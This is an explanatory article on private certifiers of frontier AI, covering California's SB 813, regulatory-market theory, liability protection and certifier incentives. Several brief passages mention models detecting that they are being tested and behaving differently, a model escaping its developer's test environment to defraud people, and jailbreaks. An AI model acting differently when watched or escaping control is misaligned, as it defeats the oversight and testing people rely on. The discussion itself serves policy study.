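# Multistakeholder regulatory organizations for frontier AI: how private certifiers would be chosen, supervised and kept independent

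## What a private certifier of AI would do

A multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) is a private body that a government authorizes to certify AI models and applications as acceptably safe. The name comes from SB 813, a 2025 California bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that offered developers legal protection in exchange for certification. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, was a nonprofit that hoped to become an MRO itself, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 has no certificates, and its outside assessors are called independent verification organizations (IVOs).

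The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) defined a multistakeholder regulatory organization (MRO) as an entity that the state's Attorney General has designated as one and that certifies that developers have exercised "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. Most of the debate about such bodies concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but the bill covered any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output. Developers could therefore have applied for certification of a new chatbot model or of hospital scheduling software.

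### Why legislators considered private certifiers

One reason for using private certifiers was that they could revise their safety tests whenever their experts thought them out of date. A legislature that writes a particular test into a statute has to pass another statute to change it, and AI models change several times a year. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argued in ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* that outside verification keeps pace with the technology "instead of freezing a single test into law".

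Another argument was expertise. The bill's findings favored "semiprivate standards organizations with sector-specific expertise" over government agencies, on the view that people who understand these models mostly work outside government. But the government would still have to choose and supervise the certifiers, and several groups told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the Attorney General's office might lack the money and technical knowledge to do so. Without that knowledge, the office may struggle to evaluate a certifier's plan for assessing models.

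Developers now run most safety assessments of their own models or hire contractors to run them, which creates a conflict of interest because they have products to sell. Outside assessors could reduce that conflict and bring in expertise that a single company lacks, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). By July 2026, legislators had introduced several bills to require independent AI audits but had enacted none of the requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

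In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball responded to these complaints with a full proposal. The government would authorize and oversee private certifiers. Developers could choose whether to seek certification, and those that were certified would receive legal protection.

### The SB 1047 veto and the governor's expert panel

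California had first tried more conventional regulation. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and keep the ability to shut their models down. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the Attorney General, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the work.

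Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training. He argued that a large model doing trivial work would face strict rules while a small, specialized and possibly more dangerous model would face none, and that the public might feel safer than it was. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that any workable framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He did not mention private certifiers, but SB 813's drafters claimed to meet this demand six months later.

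In the month of the veto, Newsom also asked three senior academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, called third-party risk assessment "essential". It argued that transparency is limited because developers can disclose only what they know, and on their own they do not know enough about a technology this new. It also argued that outsiders are more numerous than any company's safety team, come from more varied backgrounds, and can work without a contract that ties them to the developer.

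Bommasani and colleagues based part of their case for independent assessment on the oil industry. ExxonMobil's own researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. They argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers the evidence decades earlier. They were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

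Evidence about AI risks can change within months. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out as a draft in March 2025, and the final version three months later concluded that the evidence of models helping novices toward chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had already grown.

The panel's report supports the case for MROs only in part. The panel took no position on any bill, and the assessors it mainly had in mind were the thousands of independent researchers willing to probe these models, whom companies can shut out through their terms of service. It also said that a developer whose good practices an outsider has verified might reduce its exposure to lawsuits, which is close to the reasoning behind SB 813. In his office's press release on the 2026 law, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney claimed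 that the law "codifies" one of the panel's primary recommendations. The claim is fair for independent evaluation, but the panel's discussion of third-party assessment contains no plan for a class of state-designated evaluators.

### Five acts that are easy to confuse

People in this debate use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) almost interchangeably. Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI* that the terms risk losing their meaning. They cover at least five different activities, and a scheme that does one of them well may not do the others at all.

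Testing a model means measuring what it can do or how it behaves. For example, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Outside testers may use a different method from the developer's or supply specialist knowledge that the developer lacks, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body. A test only produces a finding, and someone else still has to decide what level of virology skill is unacceptable in a model. The finding may also be wrong, since models can often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently once the public is using them.

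Auditing a company against its own safety plan checks its conduct. For example, Anthropic's published policy in early 2025 required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 the company added such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. An auditor would check whether those safeguards were in place when the policy required them. A California law enacted in 2025 and in effect since January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so auditors there have a document to work from. But auditors cannot fix a weak plan, and a company may pass more easily with a vague plan than with a demanding one, which it could fail on a detail.

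Certifying a product goes a step further, because the certifier formally states that a particular model or application meets a set standard. For a car's driving system, for example, a certifier would decide what counts as safe enough, examine the system, and issue or refuse the certificate. Software is harder to certify than, say, a ladder, because the developer can change it the week after approval. SB 813 therefore required would-be MROs to specify how long a certificate lasts and how large an update has to be before the developer must apply again.

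Accreditation assesses the certifier itself. Under the 2025 bill, the Attorney General would have reviewed an applicant's plan, staff and independence from the industry, and designated it for three years. No one would have examined an AI model as part of that process. Ball and others speak of "licensing" the private certifiers, which can be mistaken for licensing AI companies.

If the state licensed developers, a company would need its permission to build or sell advanced models at all, much as a bank needs a charter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this in June 2026 when he called for rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory third-party testing and power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. But he described permission for each model, so a company whose model failed could keep operating and submit another.

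Drafters can confuse certifying a developer's conduct with certifying its products. SB 813 first directed MROs to certify conduct, but made legal protection depend on whether the MRO had certified the model or application. The Senate Judiciary Committee could not tell which the MROs were supposed to certify, and McNerney agreed to amend the bill so that they would certify only products.

### What a certificate could be worth in court

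A developer might want a certificate to improve its reputation, but protection from lawsuits was the bigger benefit in the 2025 proposals. The value of that protection depends on a few legal terms.

Negligence is injuring someone by failing to take ordinary care. The injured person has to prove the carelessness and that it caused the harm, but not that anyone meant to do harm. Negligence is part of tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation whether or not they had a contract with the person who hurt them.

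The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave an example of what a certificate might change. A company buys a certified AI application for its fleet of self-driving cars. It notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the street anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian, and the family sues.

If the certificate has no special legal status, it is only evidence. The company can tell the court that it relied on a product that met a respected standard, but the court can still find that a careful company would have kept the cars off the road. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which opposed the bill, argued that this arrangement already gives good standards the weight they deserve.

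An affirmative defense is a fact that defeats a claim if the defendant proves it, even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. Under SB 813's first text, the defendant would have had this defense if an MRO had certified the application at the time of the injury. The family could prove that the defendant ignored the safety problems and still lose, unless it also showed intentional misconduct, which is very hard to do.

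A rebuttable presumption is weaker. The court assumes that the developer took due care, but drops that assumption if the evidence points the other way. McNerney accepted this version in April 2025, for developers only, so it would not have protected the fleet operator in the example. If the developer's own engineers had written memos about the fault, the family could present the memos in court and might well overcome the presumption. Since people who sue for negligence have to prove carelessness anyway, such a presumption disadvantages them far less than an affirmative defense does.

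Ball had sketched something broader than either. In the newsletter essay Hyperdimensional's *putting private governance into action*, certified developers receive a "safe harbor" from all tort liability in the state. (The governor's panel also used the phrase "safe harbor", for the protection of outside researchers who test models, and added a footnote so that nobody would confuse the two.)

The committee's analysts thought that fear of lawsuits keeps a company looking for new dangers after release, and that a certified company would do only what the certificate required. According to SB 813's findings, however, the promise of legal protection would lead developers to accept a higher standard of care that they could otherwise ignore. The outcome depends largely on whether the certifier requires more care than the threat of a lawsuit already produces, and nobody can determine that from the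 text of a bill.

### Five questions about any certifier

Schemes for private certification differ in many details, but the answers to five questions account for most of what matters.

1. Who appoints the certifier? It could be an elected official, a specialist agency, an industry body, or nobody. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the Attorney General on the ground that the job calls for technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

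2. What standard does the certifier apply? It might be a statute, a published technical standard, the developer's own plan or the certifier's own judgment. The Chamber complained that SB 813 left "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" without objective criteria. Precise wording would not settle everything, because experts still find it hard to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure.

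3. Who chooses the certifier, and who pays? Today evaluators usually sign contracts with the companies they assess. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan reported what some of them had told her in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". A developer with several certifiers to choose from can also pick the one most likely to approve, a practice known as certifier shopping. Sellers of bonds did much the same with rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A contingent fee, which depends on the result of the assessment, would make things worse. One suggested remedy, which Anthropic has endorsed, is for companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool.

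4. What does approval earn? Possible rewards run from public trust through government contracts and protection in court to permission to sell at all. A larger reward attracts more applicants and also gives them more reason to want an easy examiner. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the same station that organizations assessed only to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum. If almost every applicant succeeds and success says little about actual risk, certification has become a formality.

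5. What happens when the certifier is wrong? A certifier can refuse a safe product, which costs the developer money, or approve a dangerous one, which may cost a stranger their life. Under SB 813's first text, an MRO that approved the fatal driving system stood to lose its designation, and the bill provided no other penalty for it. The argument in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* is for compulsory liability insurance instead: an insurer that misjudges a model pays for the mistake out of its own capital.

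## The theory: licensed private regulators that compete

The idea of letting private regulators compete to oversee AI companies is older than SB 813, and its first version was stricter than the bill. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set out the general model in a 2017 book, and *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) applied it to AI. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, so he belongs to the industry that the scheme would regulate. The fullest account is *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), and a law journal published an updated version in 2026.

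Hadfield and Clark see two faults in existing approaches. Governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a goal such as "no unfair discrimination" into requirements for an AI system. When governments rely instead on standards written by industry engineers, they give those engineers decisions that voters should control. This hardly mattered for steam boilers, since everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. But people disagree about what fair treatment is, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published a document on bias in AI systems. The public also cannot easily read such documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for ISO's first fourteen AI standards, under a license that forbade them to share copies.

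Their answer is a regulatory market, in which government decides what results it wants and private regulators compete to find ways of achieving them.

### How a regulatory market would work

Government first sets the outcomes, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. To get a license, a private regulator must show that its methods will achieve these outcomes. Private regulators can be companies or nonprofits, and government licenses several in each field.

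The law requires every company in the field to buy regulation from one of the licensed regulators. Each company chooses its regulator and can later switch. Once the company signs the contract, the regulator can set requirements for it, monitor it and fine it. Hadfield and Clark imagine fairly intrusive methods. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from the vehicles, use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, and change the algorithms that caused it. They want private investors to pay for inventing these tools because they think governments are bad at that kind of work.

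Government also audits the regulators. It might compare accident rates among regulators' clients, or send its own attackers against drones that a regulator has approved. If a regulator's clients do badly, government can put conditions on its license, suspend it or revoke it. This differs from self-regulation, in which companies choose their own goals.

A private regulator could hold licenses in several countries. In one example, seven regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups alike. Some audit the training data, some test the results, and one asks panels of ordinary people, much like juries. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A developer could then enter three countries through one regulator licensed in all of them, even if their governments had never agreed on a common standard.

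Hadfield and Clark also apply the scheme to the danger that someone uses a frontier model to make biological weapons. Government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would license companies whose tests justified "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state actors produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learned more. Because they could not count attacks the way a transport agency counts crashes, the "outcome" here is their judgment about the quality of the tests.

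In this design, companies compare regulators by cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark write that regulators do not compete on quality, because each has to achieve the government's outcomes to keep its license. When the government checks those outcomes well, a regulator can win customers only by achieving them more cheaply or with less disruption. Poor checking also lets a regulator win customers by doing less.

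### What the scheme needs from government

The market has to be large enough for each regulator to have several clients and worry about losing them. Otherwise, it will have little reason to improve. Hadfield and Clark admit that a field with only two or three developers could hardly support such a market. They suggest antitrust enforcement, limits on any one regulator's market share, and rules that make switching easy. None of these measures would create more frontier developers, so the problem is most serious for the models that worry people most.

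Regulators also have to stay independent of the AI companies they regulate, but they may help those companies cheat because the companies are their customers. Hadfield and Clark reply that government would have an easier job than it has now, since it could watch five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 companies. They add that rival regulators would have a reason to expose a competitor that was winning business by ignoring violations. The first reply is weak for frontier AI, where there might be about as many regulators as developers.

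Above all, the government has to pay for supervision and be willing to punish a failing regulator. Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what happens otherwise. Before the 2008 financial crisis, no government body formally supervised the credit rating agencies, and the law shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the agency's oversight was inadequate. A regulatory market would move some of the cost of regulation from taxpayers to companies, but the government would still need its own technical experts. Clark and Hadfield found more encouraging examples in the private certification of medical devices and in the United Kingdom's approved regulators of legal services.

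They also worry about too much intervention. After a widely reported accident, legislators might start dictating methods to the private regulators, and companies would then take those regulators less seriously.

### Ball's voluntary version

Ball cites Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of the largest inspirations for his framework, but he made participation voluntary and added the legal protection. He was a fellow at Fathom, SB 813's sponsor, when he published the framework, though he wrote that the views were his own.

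A commission of officials and outside experts would license the private bodies and periodically review them. Each body would publish its own technical standards and audit its clients once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable if, for example, a model escaped from the developer's test environment and defrauded people. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

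To justify the protection, Ball compares AI to the telephone network and the electricity supply. If a swindler uses the phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that a court could call almost any misuse foreseeable. He also cites estimates that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches the victims. The comparison with telephones is imperfect because AI developers have a kind of control over how their models are used that a phone company does not have over what its customers say. Ball's own list of possible safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), and he says that only the developer can take primary responsibility for them.

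Hadfield and Clark's scheme requires a company to hire a regulator even if it dislikes all of them. Ball's is voluntary, so a company can stay out and accept ordinary liability. A certifier therefore has to be more attractive than both its rivals and no certification at all. Ball regards this as a useful test of whether private governance works better than lawsuits, but it also gives certifiers another reason to be lenient.

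The two schemes also differ on who sets the goal. Hadfield and Clark rely on outcomes set by government to stop regulators from competing by lowering quality. Ball wants the commission to judge applicants mainly on technical ability, and he would not give it broad power to make rules. Legislators could set measurable targets later, once they had data on actual harm. Until then, the main protection against a weak private standard would be the commission's power to refuse or revoke a license.

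Ball relies on the commission's power to revoke licenses to prevent a race to the bottom, which California's Senate Judiciary Committee also feared under SB 813. Suppose that companies A and B both choose certifier C because it is lenient, and one of B's models then causes a major harm. If the commission revokes C's license, A loses its legal protection along with B. Both companies therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier they know is lax. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

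He also offers weaker versions of the legal protection, which could cover only accidents below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage, or could be a rebuttable presumption. To keep certifiers independent, he suggests that their staff sell any shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry stay off their boards, and that the law limit the proportion of former industry employees on their staff.

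### A strict certifier and a lax one

The following illustrative figures can be used to estimate how strong the threat of revocation would have to be. Two certifiers offer one-year certificates with the same legal value. The strict one charges $2 million and requires safety work that costs the developer $8 million, including the cost of delay. The lax one charges $1 million and requires $1 million of work. A serious accident would do $300 million of damage. The chance of one during the year is 1 percent after the strict certifier's safety work and 5 percent after the lax one's.

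| Developer's cost for the year, in $ million | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 2 | 1 |
| Safety work and delay | 8 | 1 |
| Total with full legal protection | 10 | 2 |
| Expected damages without protection | 3 | 15 |
| Total without legal protection | 13 | 17 |

The strict certifier costs a developer $8 million more than the lax one but prevents an expected $12 million of accident damage. If certificates give no legal protection, the developer therefore saves an expected $4 million by choosing the strict certifier. If both certificates give full protection, the developer saves $8 million by choosing the lax one, because it no longer pays for accidents. Legal protection doesn't make those accidents any less likely, so society is still better off under the strict certifier.

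A supervisor could correct this with a penalty. Let *q* be the chance that it catches a developer with an undeserved certificate during the year, and *L* the developer's loss if it does. The lax certificate then costs 2 + *qL* (in millions), against 10 for the strict one. The strict certifier is the better choice when *qL* is more than $8 million. If the supervisor catches half of the undeserved certificates, the loss has to exceed $16 million. If it catches one in ten, the loss has to exceed $80 million, and at one in fifty, $400 million. (This assumes that the supervisor never punishes the strict certifier's clients by mistake.)

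To add Ball's remedy to the same calculation, suppose that when the commission revokes a certifier's license, the developer also loses protection for the accident that prompted the decision. With the lax certifier, the developer's expected damages are $15 million times the chance that the commission revokes the license after an accident. That chance has to be above 8 in 15, or about 53 percent, to deter the developer. The commission might well revoke less often than that, since revocation would also punish the certifier's other clients. It would probably be even more reluctant if most of the industry used the same certifier. If the developer lost protection only for later accidents, the threat would be weaker, because the developer could get a new certificate from another certifier.

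A rebuttable presumption would leave the developer with some of the risk. If the developer expected to pay a fraction *k* of any damages whichever certifier it chose, the strict one would be cheaper only if 12*k* was more than 8, which means *k* would have to be over two-thirds. In practice, people suing a lax certifier's client might find better evidence of carelessness and overturn the presumption more often, which would help the strict certifier.

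### Paying the regulators to be thorough

The example takes the two certifiers' conduct as given. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked in *Both eyes open* what would make a private regulator thorough. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies of more successful players and occasionally try something new.

The model has 50 private regulators, 50 AI companies, and a government that sets the regulators' payments. Each regulator is either high-quality or low-quality. Being high-quality costs a regulator one more unit of profit and gives it some chance of catching an unsafe company (60 percent in the main example). Low-quality regulators catch nobody. Companies see their regulator's quality before they decide whether to be safe. They can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only under a high-quality regulator.

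In Bova and colleagues' model, companies race to a new AI capability worth a large prize. Skipping safety makes a company faster but risks a disaster in which it loses the prize. If a regulator catches a company skipping safety, the company has to slow down, in the main example to half the speed of a safe company. Bova and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a regulator to shut a powerful company out of the market completely.

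They compared two ways of paying regulators. Under a "bounty" incentive, the government pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, it always pays the regulator but takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe behavior. Their formulas, with their payment of 1.2 units, give a regulator the following profits:

| Companies' behavior | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
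|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Because the government pays the bounty only when a regulator catches a violator, a regulator thorough enough to deter violations earns nothing for its extra work. In the simulations, regulators gave up on quality and companies behaved as if there were no regulation. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty might tempt regulators to invent violations. A reputation system that gave the highest ratings to regulators that caught the most companies would have the same faults.

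The vigilant incentive worked better because it also paid for deterrence. In the last row, a regulator whose clients adjust to its effort earns 0.2 by being thorough and nothing by being careless. The payment must exceed the extra cost of high quality, which is one unit here. But when companies are always safe, a regulator makes more money by cutting its effort, and some did so until unsafe behavior returned. The vigilant incentive therefore made companies safer on average, but it did not keep all of them safe all the time.

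It was useful mainly in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to take risks. Without effective regulation, the zone covers disaster risks between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is how many times faster a company works if it skips safety. If *s* is 1.5, the range is 33 to 78 percent. (The 2023 preprint prints these inequalities the other way round, but its main example, with a risk of 60 percent, lies in the zone only on this reading.) Below the zone, speed is better for society in the model, and regulators who slow companies down do harm.

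In an illustrative case for large language models, with a risk of about 50 percent and a speed advantage of about four, a regulatory market would mostly regulate too much. That result depends on assuming that a disaster harms only the company responsible. When the case also included harm to outsiders equal to about 20 percent of the technology's benefit to society, regulatory markets did much more good.

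Bova and colleagues also replaced the private regulators with a single government regulator that was equally good at catching unsafe companies. Unlike the market, it deterred all unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone. But it also kept punishing companies outside the zone, where private regulators stopped investing because they could not make a profit. On balance, the market did better when nobody knew how large the risks were. This supports private regulators only if one worries a good deal about slowing AI unnecessarily.

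There are two further reasons for caution. First, companies in the model are matched with a regulator, so they cannot shop for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that real companies would probably pay more to a regulator they expected to judge them favorably. Second, *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024), the peer-reviewed version, reported that the incentives had a weaker effect when about ten companies dominated the AI market, which is closer to the situation at the frontier.

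The vigilant incentive also requires the government to discover every violation that a regulator misses. If the government discovers only a fraction *d* of them, a careless regulator keeps its payment the rest of the time. The payment then has to be more than 1/*d* times the extra cost of doing the job well, instead of just more than that cost. If the government discovered one in ten missed violations, it would have to pay each regulator more than ten times the extra cost.

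### When competition would raise quality

The best argument for competition is that nobody yet knows how to regulate frontier AI, so it makes sense to try several methods. Ball expects certifiers to specialize, for example in open-weight models (models that anyone can download and alter). He also thinks competition would keep regulation from growing steadily more complicated and expensive, as he believes it does under a single agency. These benefits are plausible, but they concern variety and cost, and a certifier could also keep its costs low by doing careless work.

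Competition normally improves a product when buyers can tell good from bad and want the good one. Developers can tell whether an audit is thorough, but they may not want a thorough one. A hospital or bank that uses the developer's model wants a thorough audit but usually sees only the certificate. Ball hopes that reputation will solve this, since AI companies want to sell to large firms in regulated industries. That could work if customers learned which certifiers were strict and rejected certificates from the others. A law that gives all certificates equal value makes this harder to learn.

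The supervisor has a similar difficulty, because serious accidents are rare. In the illustrative example, suppose that each certifier has five clients and that accidents at different companies are independent. The lax certifier's clients would still have a 77 percent chance of going a year without an accident, compared with 95 percent for the strict certifier's clients. The supervisor could therefore learn little about either certifier from a year without accidents. Ordinary car crashes are common enough for government to count them and compare regulators fairly quickly, which is why Hadfield and Clark's scheme looks more convincing for self-driving cars than for biological weapons.

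Critics have proposed other observers, including insurers. Under the compulsory insurance scheme in AI Frontiers, an insurer would have much more reason than the developer to hire a strict certifier, because the insurer would pay for an accident. But if Ball's safe harbor had already protected the developer from the claim, the insurer would have nothing to lose, so the two proposals do not fit together well. Ball's history of tort law also gives a reason to doubt the insurance market. In the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day care providers and many others unable to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all. Insurers might find the risks of frontier AI even harder to price.

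Another option is to change who pays the certifier. There is field evidence on this from pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, and from the website privacy seal TRUSTe. Government could also do some of the audits itself. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and Gandhi (2024) used nine auditing regimes from other industries to work out what public bodies should audit in advanced AI and how much capacity they would need.

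A government that leaves all certification to private bodies could still re-examine some certified models. In the illustrative example, if it checked one model in ten each year and always recognized an undeserved certificate, a penalty of just over $80 million would make developers prefer the strict certifier. If it recognized only half of the undeserved certificates it checked, the penalty would have to be more than $160 million. Its examiners would need to understand frontier models well enough to notice what the certifier had missed, and they would need the same access to the models as the certifier had.

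## California's 2025 bill: certification in exchange for legal protection

SB 813 was the first major bill to turn private AI governance into legislative language, as the policy researcher Anton Leicht wrote in The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*. It began as something else. The version that Senator McNerney introduced on February 21, 2025 would have changed how long occupational therapists keep their clients' records. On March 26 he replaced its contents with a plan for multistakeholder regulatory organizations. (Legislators in Sacramento often reuse a minor bill in this way once the deadline for introducing new ones has passed.)

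The March text offered developers roughly the exchange Ball had proposed, except that the state's Attorney General, rather than a commission, would choose the private bodies.

### What an applicant had to promise

Any organization could apply to become an MRO. The press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, described MROs as nonprofits, but the bill text published by the California Legislature did not require this.

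The bill required the Attorney General to decide whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the products it would certify. It listed four things to consider: the applicant's staff and their qualifications, the quality of its plan, its independence from the AI industry, and whether it served a particular part of that industry. The Attorney General would judge the plan's quality by how rigorous the evaluation methods were and how the applicant meant to develop measurable standards, so an applicant did not need to have any standards yet.

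The plan had ten parts. It had to describe how the applicant would audit models and applications, before and after release, to verify that their developers had taken heightened care. It had to address high-impact risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control. It also had to explain how developers would report dangers and incidents to the applicant, what a certificate would cover and how long it would last, and how the applicant would publish audit data without exposing trade secrets or helping companies collude.

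The bill let an MRO use outside security vendors to test a product, but the MRO then needed a method of training and certifying them. It also needed ways to protect whistleblowers at certified developers, respond when a developer stopped complying, report wider societal risks and benefits, and work with federal authorities and other states.

For most of these parts, the bill required "an approach" but set no minimum. If one applicant planned to interview a developer's safety staff once a year and another planned to spend a month attacking the model, both would have had an approach to auditing. Only the Attorney General's opinion of the two plans could have distinguished them.

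The bill also barred the Attorney General from modifying a plan, which presumably protected the experts' technical choices from officials who understood them less well. The office could only approve a plan or reject it and explain why, and the bill also required it to designate at least one MRO. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, which jointly opposed the bill, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that this duty seemed to apply even if no applicant met the bill's requirements. An applicant without a serious rival would have had little reason to improve its plan.

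A designation lasted three years, during which the MRO had to carry out the plan it had submitted, and the bill had no procedure for amending one. A precise plan would have been easier to enforce but could have gone out of date within months as models changed. The flexibility that supporters promised therefore depended on somewhat vague plans, which would have let an MRO change its tests but would have been hard to supervise.

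The bill required each MRO to report annually to the Attorney General and the Legislature on the capabilities of current models, the adequacy of existing tests, the developers and vendors that held certificates, the aggregate results of its assessments, and whether developers had made the changes it demanded. The Attorney General could probably have seen from these reports whether an MRO approved nearly every applicant. But because the results were only aggregate, the reports would not have shown why a particular model had passed. The MRO had to keep its documents for ten years, but the bill did not expressly let the Attorney General inspect them.

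The Attorney General could revoke a designation on any of five grounds:

- the MRO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate;
- the MRO systematically failed to follow its plan;
- a material change compromised its independence from the industry;
- new technology had made its methods obsolete;
- a model or application it had certified caused significant harm.

The three advocacy groups objected to the qualifying words. An MRO could keep its designation if it misled the Attorney General about something that wasn't "material", broke its plan occasionally, or certified products that caused many harms, each too small to be "significant". But an MRO that had done its job well could lose its designation after a single serious accident. The bill said that the Attorney General "may" revoke a designation, so the office could have chosen not to revoke in any of these cases.

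### Independence without a threshold

The bill required the Attorney General to consider an applicant's independence but did not say how much was enough. A body that received half its income from one AI developer could have applied, and the Attorney General might have designated it after weighing its ties to the developer against its expertise.

After that, the MRO had to audit itself each year, covering the composition of its board, its resources, its funding sources and the role of civil society representatives in its work, and send its findings to the Attorney General. No outsider had to confirm them. The revocation ground on independence covered only changes that compromised it, so an MRO that had been close to the industry from the start, and had disclosed this in its application, would have been safe on that ground.

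The bill also did not address what MROs could charge developers. It did not prohibit contingent fees or stop an MRO from earning most of its income from one large client.

In a client advisory, the law firm Pillsbury wrote that certification could become a "strategic asset" in litigation and suggested that readers "explore board and advisory roles with emerging MROs". The March text would not have barred a developer's executive from taking such a seat, as long as the Attorney General still considered the MRO independent enough.

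Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had its own interest in the bill. In Sacramento a sponsor is the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, itself included, had the expertise to become MROs. The three advocacy groups doubted that any organization in the country except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. According to Fathom's *Open Letter* page, philanthropists fund the organization and it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers. That is a good answer to the suspicion that AI companies were behind the bill. But a prospective certifier still helped to design the rules for admitting certifiers, and it would have gained from a scheme that many developers wanted to join.

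### The case that Fathom and the academics made

Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* starts with the history of standard time. North America had at least 144 local times in the nineteenth century, which caused missed trains and collisions. The railroad companies agreed on standard time zones in 1883, but the federal government did not write them into law until 1918. Freedman's other main example is the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community of engineers that has developed the internet's technical protocols since 1986.

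These cases of private rule-making resemble AI safety only in part. A railroad that ignored the common timetable risked wrecking its own trains, and a network that ignored the common protocols could not connect to the others, so companies had a strong reason to comply once they had agreed. A developer that skips a safety test, however, may save money while others suffer the harm.

Fathom also polled voters and found that 65 percent would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts, working with government, to develop guardrails for AI. Fifty percent would trust the companies alone, and 45 percent would trust the federal government. The results show support for mixed bodies in general, but as far as Freedman reported, Fathom did not ask about protecting certified companies from lawsuits.

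He gave two reasons for starting with tort law. Every state has it, so a standard of care that experts defined in California could influence courts elsewhere. Tort law also covers physical injury and property damage, which Fathom considered some of the most serious near-term risks, though he admitted that many AI harms fall outside it. In its response to the governor's expert panel, Fathom added that other states could recognize the same MROs, so a national system might develop without Congress. Fathom expected banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses to adopt AI sooner if they knew in advance who would be liable for what.

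Freedman's experience running Colorado's introduction of legal marijuana had made him doubt that anyone could write good rules at the first attempt. Officials there had not foreseen how the market for edibles would develop and had to change the rules once they saw the problem. In *Private Governance*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with him and Hadfield, he said that AI would be far harder to predict and that independent experts should be able to keep revising what counts as good practice.

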